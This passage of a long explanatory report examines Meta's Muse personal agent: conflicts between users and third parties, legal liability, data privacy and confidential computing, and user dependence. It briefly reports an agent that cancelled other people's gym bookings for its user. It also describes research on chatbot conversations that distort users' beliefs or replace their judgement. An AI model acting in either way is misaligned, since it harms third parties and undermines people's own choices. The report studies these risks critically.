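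Muse also let Robb down in that case, so a better-aligned agent would have spared both men the trouble. Cases are harder when the agent gives its user exactly what he asked for. The Australian whose agent cancelled other people's gym bookings got his classes. Better alignment to the user doesn't help the people who lost their places unless the user cares about them.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) sets out how its models should handle such conflicts. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, but it is subject to human oversight and to firm boundaries set by OpenAI. Under the spec, a model should serve what people value and should ordinarily treat their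 instructions as the clearest sign of it.

If a user asks for a place in a full gym class, the agent should join the waiting list, because someone who asks for a place usually wants a free one. If the user explicitly wants other people removed from the class, faithfulness to the user conflicts with minimising harm. The agent should clearly refuse to break into the booking system. It is much less clear whether an agent should reserve tables at four restaurants while its user decides where to eat, since that is legal but takes tables from other people.

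Meta likewise puts the user's goals first within limits the company sets, while Microsoft's draft code ranks the operator above the user. OpenAI's approach would probably let a model write the school's letter about standardised testing, as Meta's would.

Like Microsoft's code, the Model Spec is a statement of aims, and OpenAI can rewrite it, as it did in October. Users of any of these agents therefore depend on the supplier to set fair boundaries and train a model that respects them.

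### Who answers in law

Suppose a user asks Muse to book a flight to San Jose, meaning the city in California. Muse chooses a non-refundable ticket to San José, Costa Rica, and buys it after she approves the purchase on her phone without reading it closely. The airline did nothing wrong, so she will probably have to pay for the ticket.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and courts generally treat it as a tool of the person using it. In the US, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The Act also lets people undo certain mistakes they make when dealing with a shop's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct them. That probably doesn't help a user whose own agent made the mistake, particularly if the user then approved it.

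Courts elsewhere have also been reluctant to undo agreements made by software. In 2020, Singapore's highest court refused to cancel cryptocurrency trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the programmer knew when writing the software, and found no knowledge of a mistake that would justify cancelling the trades.

The same reasoning could apply to a lease or a gym contract that Muse signs. If the user gave it authority to sign, or led the other side to believe she had, the contract likely binds her. Robb's buyer could have argued that they had a deal at the price Muse accepted, since the messages came from Robb's own account.

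Some protections apply to purchases. Link covers lost and damaged items and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. Shoppers in the UK and the EU can usually cancel an online order for goods within 14 days, but they don't have this right for flights. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a card company could argue that a customer who gave her agent access to the card had authorised its purchases.

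She could also try to recover the money from Meta, but Paul reports that Muse's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument that legal liability gives companies a strong reason to prevent harm. If the user pays for a wrong ticket, Meta's main reason to prevent the mistake is the risk of losing her as a customer.

Regulators can change this. Meta revised Muse's terms in talks with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority before launching there in November, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The authority didn't publish details of the changes. *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, 2026) compares the British and American terms and finds that Meta is liable for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK. British law already stops companies from using their terms to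 escape the duty to provide a service with reasonable care.

EU law may matter more for physical harm. Its new product liability rules treat software as a product and make the manufacturer liable if a defect injures someone, whether or not that person was the customer. If Muse forgot Tom's sesame allergy and put hummus on the menu, Tom could claim against Meta, but he would have to show that Muse was defective and that the defect caused his reaction. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as the wrong plane ticket. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Muse reached the EU two days before that date, so the first such case may depend on whether an updated Muse counts as a new product.

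## Who can read, use and demand the agent's data

Suppose a clinic emails a Muse user to say that her blood test suggests diabetes and that she should book a second test. She asks Muse to arrange it. Her email provider already has the message, and Muse makes further copies on the computers of a company that earns nearly all its money from advertising.

### Where the email goes

Muse reads a user's email through its connection to her mailbox and works on it in her virtual machine, which Sheasha calls the "system of record" for everything the user puts in Muse. The model runs on other Meta servers, so the text has to be sent there too. A second set of models checks the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and dangerous requests. The virtual machine also sends out some telemetry, or data about how the product is running.

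If Muse's hourly update records the diabetes in her notes, deleting the email won't remove it from the notes. To book the test, Muse may also have to tell another clinic why she needs it, and that clinic would then have its own record.

So far, only programs at Meta read users' Muse data. Meta's policy bars its staff from looking at it, but David Singleton, who runs consumer engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs, has acknowledged that doing so would be technically possible.

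Other users are a smaller risk. Koebler explains that an agent might reach other people's machines if it escaped its virtual machine. Several of the flaws Meta found before launch were in the Linux software that keeps virtual machines apart. Meta now offers its largest bounty, up to $300,000, for reporting a new escape.

### Training and advertising

Axios reported that the setting that lets Meta train models on people's queries was on by default at launch. It was still on by default when Muse reached the EU, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). Turning it off also excludes earlier conversations from future training, but doesn't change models Meta has already trained.

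Meta excludes interactions that contain private messages, including emails, so the clinic's message should stay out of training. But if she later asks Muse what someone with diabetes should eat, her question reveals the same fact without containing an email, so the exclusion would not apply. It is less clear whether it applies if Muse answers using a note it made from the email.

Information about her diabetes could reach Meta's advertising systems even if Meta keeps its promise not to share Muse conversations and files with them. Many online shops use Meta's tracking software to report sales to Meta so it can measure whether its ads work. If Muse orders glucose test strips from one of these shops, the shop may report the sale just as it would if she had bought them herself. That would fit Chen's report that purchases can still influence ads.

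In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, Constantin (2026) calls the advertising promise "a policy rather than a property of the system". Meta could change the policy without rebuilding anything, and it has made a similar change before. About two years after releasing its chatbot, Meta AI, the company announced that it would use people's conversations with the chatbot to choose the ads and posts they see. The change took effect on 16 December 2025. Someone who chats about hiking may now see ads for boots, and users can opt out only by no longer using the chatbot.

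Meta at first excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from ad targeting based on users' conversations, and said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and some other sensitive subjects for this purpose. Under those rules, Meta wouldn't use a conversation about diabetes to target ads, but it might use one about low-sugar recipes.

### Meta's record

In August 2025, a California jury found that Meta had illegally used its software inside Flo, a period-tracking app, to collect health data that women entered. Meta disputed the verdict, but the case is a good reason to ask what data reaches Meta indirectly, as well as what Muse shares.

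Meta's $18 billion settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) likewise describes claims that Meta's platforms are addictive and dangerous to children. The case is therefore less relevant here than Chen suggests in saying that Meta launched Muse weeks after a "privacy settlement".

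The states' 2023 complaint also accused Meta of collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, but privacy was too small a part of the dispute to call the whole sum a privacy settlement. A better example of a privacy settlement is the $1.4 billion that Meta agreed to pay Texas in 2024 for using face recognition on people's photos without permission.

All of this makes a technical guarantee more valuable, because a user wouldn't have to rely so much on Meta's good intentions. None of it shows that Meta is breaking its promises about Muse.

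### The promised private version

At launch, Meta said the private mode that Zuckerberg had promised in August would be a version called Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds. Meta promised it for later in 2026, but there was no public sign of it by the EU launch on 7 December.

Meta is working on privacy with Moxie Marlinspike, who has a strong record in the field. He created Signal and has also built Confer, an AI assistant meant to keep people's data unreadable to its operator, hackers and the police (Goodin, 2026, *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*).

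The system described works differently from WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, although the description makes them sound alike. When someone sends a WhatsApp message, their phone scrambles it and only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. WhatsApp's server passes the message on without unscrambling it. Muse needs the readable text of an email to book a blood test from it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large model.

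A computer at Meta therefore has to decrypt the email. Normally, whoever controls that computer could copy the readable text from its memory. Red Hat, a software company, explains that in confidential computing, the processor keeps a protected area of memory encrypted even while programs use it. The rest of the machine, including the software Meta uses to run it, can read only encrypted data.

Early trusted execution environments (TEEs) could protect only small amounts of memory and needed specially written programs. Newer ones can protect an entire virtual machine, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. For Muse, the protection would also have to cover the separate servers that run the model, or the email would be readable there.

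Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that can summarise a person's unread messages in the cloud without letting Meta or WhatsApp read them.

### How a phone can check a server

A user can't inspect a server in a Meta data centre. Remote attestation lets her phone check what software the server is running before sending it anything. In outline, it works like this:

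1. The chipmaker gives each processor a secret signing key and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. As the protected machine starts, the processor calculates a checksum of its software. This is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the program.
3. The software creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key can unlock it, and that key never leaves the protected machine.
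4. The phone sends a random number. The processor answers with a signed report that contains this number, the checksum and the public key.
5. The phone checks the signature and the random number, which shows that nobody is replaying an old report. It then looks for the checksum on a list of approved software.
6. If everything matches, the phone locks the user's data with the public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

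Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, written for the AI company's business customers, describes much the same process. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* describes using attestation to show that nobody has added or changed code in the protected area without authorization.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program keeps the user's data private. If the approved version quietly copied every email to Meta, the checksum would still match, so somebody has to read the code. Meta plans to let selected security firms examine the source code of the Confidential VM, and to publish the finished software and a log of its versions. The log would make it hard to give one user a special version that spies on her, because her phone would not connect unless Meta had listed that version where anyone could see it.

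Muse also has to store data that a private chatbot can discard. Barczentewicz's *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* describes a private chat mode, already released by Meta, in which the server processes each request without keeping the conversation. Muse has to remember its user for years and keep working while her phone is off. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the key protecting a machine's memory is temporary, so the machine needs a longer-lasting key to reopen its stored files after a restart.

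If that key is only on her phone and the server restarts while the phone is offline, Muse will have to stop until the phone reconnects. If a service in the data centre can supply the key, she has to trust that service to give it only to approved software. She also needs some way to recover her agent if she loses her phone, but every spare key is another one a thief could steal.

### Where the protection can fail

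The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed WhatsApp's system and found no way around its limits on how Meta can use the data, but concluded that the guarantees depend mainly on hardware from AMD and Nvidia. It also judged that nobody could single out one user for attack, as long as Meta didn't collude with an outside company such as Cloudflare.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. Its first lesson is never to trust data that the checksum doesn't cover. For example, if a program reads its settings from an outside file, someone could change how the program behaves by editing that file, and the checksum would stay the same. Audits are meant to find such problems, and the review explains how the ones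 it discusses were fixed. But Muse does far more than summarise messages, so auditors have more to check.

Some of the lowest-level software is also closed source. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that attestation can confirm that this software is genuine and identify its version, but outsiders can't read its source code.

In 2025, several teams of researchers also broke the hardware's protections, showing that someone with physical access to a server can recover secrets by placing a cheap device between the processor and its memory. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, worked against recent Intel and AMD chips with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker who gets a processor's signing key can fake the report in the fourth step above.

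Chipmakers generally say that these features aren't meant to stop physical attacks. That is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but Muse's users want protection from Meta, which has physical access to the servers. Meta would find it very hard to tamper with thousands of servers in secret, so the hardware would still make mass surveillance much less likely. It offers less assurance to a person whom someone at Meta or a government specifically wants to watch.

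Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, is the best-known system of this kind. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes that software so researchers can inspect it. The servers delete the data after answering, and Apple's staff cannot log in to view it.

Apple makes the chips and runs the servers, so its users have to trust one company for both. Meta would need AMD's help, or a successful attack on AMD's chips, to fake an attestation. But Apple has the bigger advantage of keeping less in the cloud, since most personal data stays on the phone, which sends only what a request needs. This design suits an assistant that answers questions better than an agent that works all night.

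A private version would also have drawbacks for Meta. Barczentewicz says private chats make personalised advertising harder and hinder safety measures that rely on human review, though he thinks Meta was right to accept both. With a Confidential VM, Meta's staff could no longer investigate a case like the mysterious bank balances unless the user sent them the records.

### What European law requires

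In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires Meta to have a legal basis for each thing it does with the email. Meta must also state its purposes, and generally can't use the data later for a purpose incompatible with them. Booking the test is easy to justify because the user asked for it. Advertising is much harder to justify, and in 2023 the EU's highest court rejected Meta's main arguments for personalising ads without consent.

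The GDPR gives extra protection to some personal information, including a person's health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, and a company usually needs the person's explicit consent to use it. This requirement is hard to apply to an agent that reads a whole mailbox, because when the user taps "allow", neither she nor Meta knows what the next email will contain.

Training on her conversations looks like the weakest point legally. A setting that is on by default doesn't count as consent, because EU law requires people to agree actively. Meta could instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in improving its models. In May 2025, a court in Cologne accepted this argument for training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. But a question about a diabetic diet is private, and legitimate interest alone doesn't permit the use of health data.

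Excluding emails and other private messages from training reduces the problem. This exclusion is the clearest addition in Meta's EU announcement compared with its US one, though it may apply everywhere. The training switch works the same way in the EU as it did at the US launch, which is a little surprising given EU law.

Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $8 billion for Meta, but they are slow. They fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the US, ten years after the original complaint.

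American users have less protection. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to clinics and insurers, but generally not to a company that a patient gives her emails to. Calling Muse an "agent" doesn't create a duty to its user either. In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center warns that the word may wrongly suggest that Muse must work in its user's best interest.

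### What a court can demand

Even a company that wants to delete people's data may not be allowed to. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles to train models. On 13 May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The newspaper thought the conversations might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles.

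The order covered hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to them, and lost. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but the court later ordered it to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A judge upheld that order in January 2026.

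The preservation order didn't cover business customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would store none of their data. A personal agent can't offer the same protection, because it has to remember things to be useful. Its records are also more revealing than most chat logs. For example, a lawyer in a divorce case would want to read Muse's notes on its user's arguments.

If the Confidential VM works, Meta could hand over only encrypted files, which would help protect users against broad orders like the one in the Times case. A court could still order the user to produce her agent's notes, just as it could order her to produce her emails.

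Governments can also demand that a company weaken its product's security. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new users in the UK after the British government secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Muse is now available in the UK, so Meta could face a similar order. A public log of software versions would at least make a secret change easier to notice.

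### People who never agreed

The clinic's email might mention that the user's brother also has diabetes. He has never used Muse and may not know that his sister does.

The GDPR mostly exempts private individuals who keep notes about their families. The exemption doesn't cover Meta when it uses a user's notes about her brother for its own purposes. The user can consent to the use of her own health information, but she can't consent for her brother. He may have the right to ask Meta for a copy of the data it holds about him, or to have it deleted.

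To tell the brother what his sister's agent has recorded about him, Meta would have to search other people's virtual machines for his name, which would be a serious invasion of their privacy. If the agent ran in a Confidential VM, Meta couldn't search it. That would protect the brother best from Meta, but it would also make it hardest for him to find out what the agent has recorded.

The agent could keep a sensitive fact about someone else only when that fact has a clear use, and show the user these notes from time to time so that she can delete them. Tom's sesame allergy would qualify because the note protects him, but a record of his divorce probably wouldn't.

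Camera glasses can record strangers as well as friends. Meta plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses in the coming months. A small light shows when Meta's glasses are recording, but a passer-by has to notice it and know what it means. In early 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that contractors in Kenya had seen people undressing and using the toilet in footage from the glasses, which they were labelling to train Meta's AI.

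Face recognition would make this worse, because the agent could identify the people it sees by name. Two Harvard students showed in 2024 that they could identify strangers by combining Meta's glasses with a public face-search website. WIRED has since found dormant face recognition code in a Meta companion app on more than 50 million phones, according to a summary alongside *Signal Alums Reveal ‘Encrypted Spaces,’ a System for Making Private Collaboration Apps*. The presence of this code doesn't show that Meta will turn the feature on.

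In the EU, identifying people by their faces would usually require each person's explicit consent. Meta could limit face recognition in its glasses to people who had agreed to it, but the glasses would still have to scan every face in view to find them.

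## How dependent users become, and whether they can leave

Zuckerberg expects people to abandon agents that serve them badly, which they can do only if they can manage without the agent or replace it. A user may be unable to leave because she has lost the skill to do the work herself, grown attached to the agent, come to rely on its judgement, or found switching too difficult. Muse is three months old, so nearly all the research on these problems concerns chatbots or medical software.

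### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Their 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

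The study had no control group, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) therefore treats such evidence as a signal that needs further testing.

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients at the start, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

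Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, because it would mean an odds ratio of about 0.73, and the Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with ratios from 0.76 to 1.12, although the two studies counted slightly different growths. But the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, unlike someone whose agent does all her shopping.

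People still learning a skill seem to be at more risk, and it matters a great deal whether they do the work or the AI does. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised maths with GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, then 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely prevented the loss in the exam. In another trial in the review, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures.

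Several experiments from 2026 point the same way:

- *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. A random 191 of them had an AI that would simply give the answer if asked. When they had to work without it, they did worse than the others and gave up more readily.
- In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI help and 100 without. The helped players finished with 27.3 of the 64 discs on average, against 21.5, but had no reliable advantage once the help stopped. Those who did best with AI tended to do worse alone.
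- *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. This is weaker evidence, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help.

These were short tasks, and most participants had little reason to care about the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over almost three years. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them.

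An adult loses little by forgetting how to compare flight prices, but she loses more if she forgets the skills she needs to check her agent's work. If Muse has chosen her insurance for five years, she will probably be worse at spotting a bad policy when it asks for her approval. Anthropic's test of its coding agent showed that people already miss most dangerous requests, and lack of practice could make that worse. No study has yet measured this effect in people who use personal agents.

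### Attachment and borrowed judgement

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the largest controlled trial of chatbots' emotional effects. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, and measured their loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, and whether they discussed personal subjects.

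None of these variations made a significant difference. People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, but they chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been less lonely without one.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is better evidence that some people become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Some users complained that their work routines had broken, and others described losing a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that people seemed more attached to specific models than they had been to earlier technology.

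OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time for good, despite petitions to keep it. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. They couldn't take the model elsewhere, because OpenAI had never released its weights.

People can also hand over their judgement without feeling any affection for the AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. In some of these, Claude wrote an entire message to a partner or relative, and the user appeared to send it word for word.

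Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for harm in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but it was more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle, and the rate rose over time. Users rated these conversations higher than others, which is also the problem with flattery. The researchers couldn't see what happened to users afterwards, and some may have been glad of the help.

Even if only one in 1,000 conversations were severe, Muse's 2.5 million daily users would have 2,500 severe conversations a day if each had one conversation. Muse's rate may well be lower, because people mostly use it for shopping. But Muse can itself send a message to a user's partner, which gives the user one less chance to reconsider. Chatbot studies may therefore overstate how attached people will become to an agent and understate how much they will let it decide.

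### What a user loses by switching

A user who leaves Muse for another company's agent would have to reconnect her email, calendar and shops and decide what the new agent may do with each. That is tedious, but it gives her a chance to remove permissions she had forgotten about. She would also lose standing tasks, such as a weekly grocery order, and her sense of when the agent needs checking, and above all she could lose what Muse remembers about her.

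Muse's written notes would be easy to move because they are plain text, and OpenClaw's users already keep theirs on their own disks. A personal adapter would be much harder to move because it is tied to one model.

Companies have more reason to help people switch to their assistants than to help them leave. By March 2026, Anthropic and Google let people bring memories from other assistants into Claude and Gemini. The user pastes a prepared request into her old assistant, which lists the information it has about her, and she copies the list into the new one. OpenAI lets people download their ChatGPT conversations.

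This takes a few minutes, but the old assistant decides what goes on the list. It could leave out Tom's sesame allergy for the same reason a short profile might. A full export of the original messages would be safer, since the new agent could search them or write its own notes. Many of those messages are in the user's mailbox, so a new agent with access to it could rebuild much of what Muse had learned. It couldn't rebuild corrections she gave only in Muse's chat, unless she exported that chat too.

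### What European law lets her take

The GDPR gives people in the EU a right to data portability, which applies to data that a company processes by automated means under a contract or with the person's consent. They can demand this data in a format that software can read and, where technically feasible, have one company send it directly to another. The company normally has a month to comply, which is a long time for a dependent user to go without an agent.

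The right to data portability covers only data that the user "provided". European regulators interpreted this fairly broadly in guidance they adopted in 2017. If a user tells Muse that she is vegetarian, she has provided that fact. Her purchase history also counts, because she produced it by using the service. But the guidance excludes what a company infers from such data. A note that she "probably wants to leave her job" would therefore fall outside the right, even if it came entirely from her own messages.

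She could still ask for a copy of that note under a separate right of access, which covers inferences about her. That right doesn't require Meta to send the note to a competitor or provide it in a form that another agent can easily use. She could copy the text of one note without much trouble, but years of notes would be harder to transfer.

Her notes about Tom are harder to classify, because his allergy is his personal data. Under the guidance, people can move data about friends and relatives as long as the new company uses it only for the user's own purposes. She could probably take the note about his sesame allergy with her, but the new company couldn't use it to advertise to Tom.

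### Amazon and other companies' agents

Moving her data to a new agent won't help a user much if shops refuse to deal with that agent. American courts have been considering this problem since 4 November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity, a startup whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for users. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf.

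On 9 March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to stop its shopping assistant from accessing Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court threw the order out on 4 August. The main federal hacking law applies to whoever intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. The court held that the shopper was the one entering Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's assistant as a tool, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

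The court's reasoning depended on how Perplexity's Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's own machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Amazon challenged the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September.

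Amazon then changed its approach. It began to block Muse on the evening of 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, points out that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon now also alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradict something the company told the appeals court. If that statement was about how Comet works and the allegation proves true, the August ruling could lose much of its force. The case is back in the lower court, which has not decided it.

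Amazon has some reasonable complaints about Muse. It says the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, and that Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Meta says Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. But Amazon also has a commercial motive, since a shopper who sends an agent doesn't see Amazon's recommendations. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the dispute within a larger fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature buys from other companies' websites.

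The August ruling may protect Muse less than it protects Comet. Muse normally browses from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so a court could decide that Meta itself is entering Amazon's computers. An agent on the user's own machine, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, looks safer on this point. But the ruling only prevents Amazon from using this reading of hacking law against an agent, and Amazon can still try to detect and block it. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

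### Rival assistants in WhatsApp

Meta objects to other companies' restrictions on access, but it also imposes its own. In October 2025 it changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from January 2026, leaving only Meta's. People had previously been able to message several of the excluded assistants in WhatsApp. In her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, mentioned ChatGPT and Perplexity as well as smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke.

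The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta in December 2025. Meta offered to let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but Ribera considered the fee too high for them to sustain. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it says that Meta's conduct appears to break EU competition rules and could do irreparable harm to a growing market.

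The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. It argued that the Commission was giving OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This complaint is fair about OpenAI, but much less so about Luzia or Poke.

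The Commission published the full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises the arguments the Commission rejected, including that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified shutting them out. The Commission has not yet made a final decision in the main case.

The European order does more for users than the American ruling, because competition law can require a dominant company to give its rivals access. But the order covers only WhatsApp, and it lets people message a rival assistant there without letting that assistant read their other conversations. A user who wants an agent to manage all her messages may still find Meta's the easiest to connect.

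### When dependence does harm

People depend on many things they couldn't replace themselves. Few drivers can repair their own engine, and most people no longer remember phone numbers. Giving up washing machines to preserve the skill of washing clothes by hand wouldn't be sensible. A disabled person who depends on an agent for tasks that would otherwise require another person may be much more independent as a result.

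These are good reasons not to treat every lost skill as a harm. But a washing machine works the same way after its owner forgets how to wash clothes by hand, and its maker can't raise the price of each wash. Muse's supplier can change the model, the rules and the price at any time. Dependence becomes dangerous when the supplier can do this and the user can no longer manage without the agent or switch to another.

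The more it costs users to switch, the more a supplier can raise its price. Suppose Muse's $20 subscription rises to $30 while an equally good rival still charges $20. If moving would take a user 20 hours and she values her time at $15 an hour, switching would cost her $300, which she would take 30 months to recover. Many people would pay the higher price instead. If good import tools cut the work to two hours, she would recover the cost in three months. Easy switching therefore also protects people who never switch, because the supplier knows they could leave.

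A supplier could also keep the price the same and make the agent worse, for instance by favouring shops that pay a fee. The user would be less likely to notice this than a higher bill. Companies often treat customers well while competing to attract them and less well once leaving is hard, so Muse's current terms are a poor guide to how Meta will treat someone who has used it for ten years.

A user can limit the danger of dependence without giving up the agent. She could save a copy of its notes every few months and occasionally choose her own insurance instead of leaving it to the agent. Similarly, airlines kept their autopilots after the US aviation regulator encouraged them in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. The regulator worried that constant use of automated systems could erode pilots' skills.
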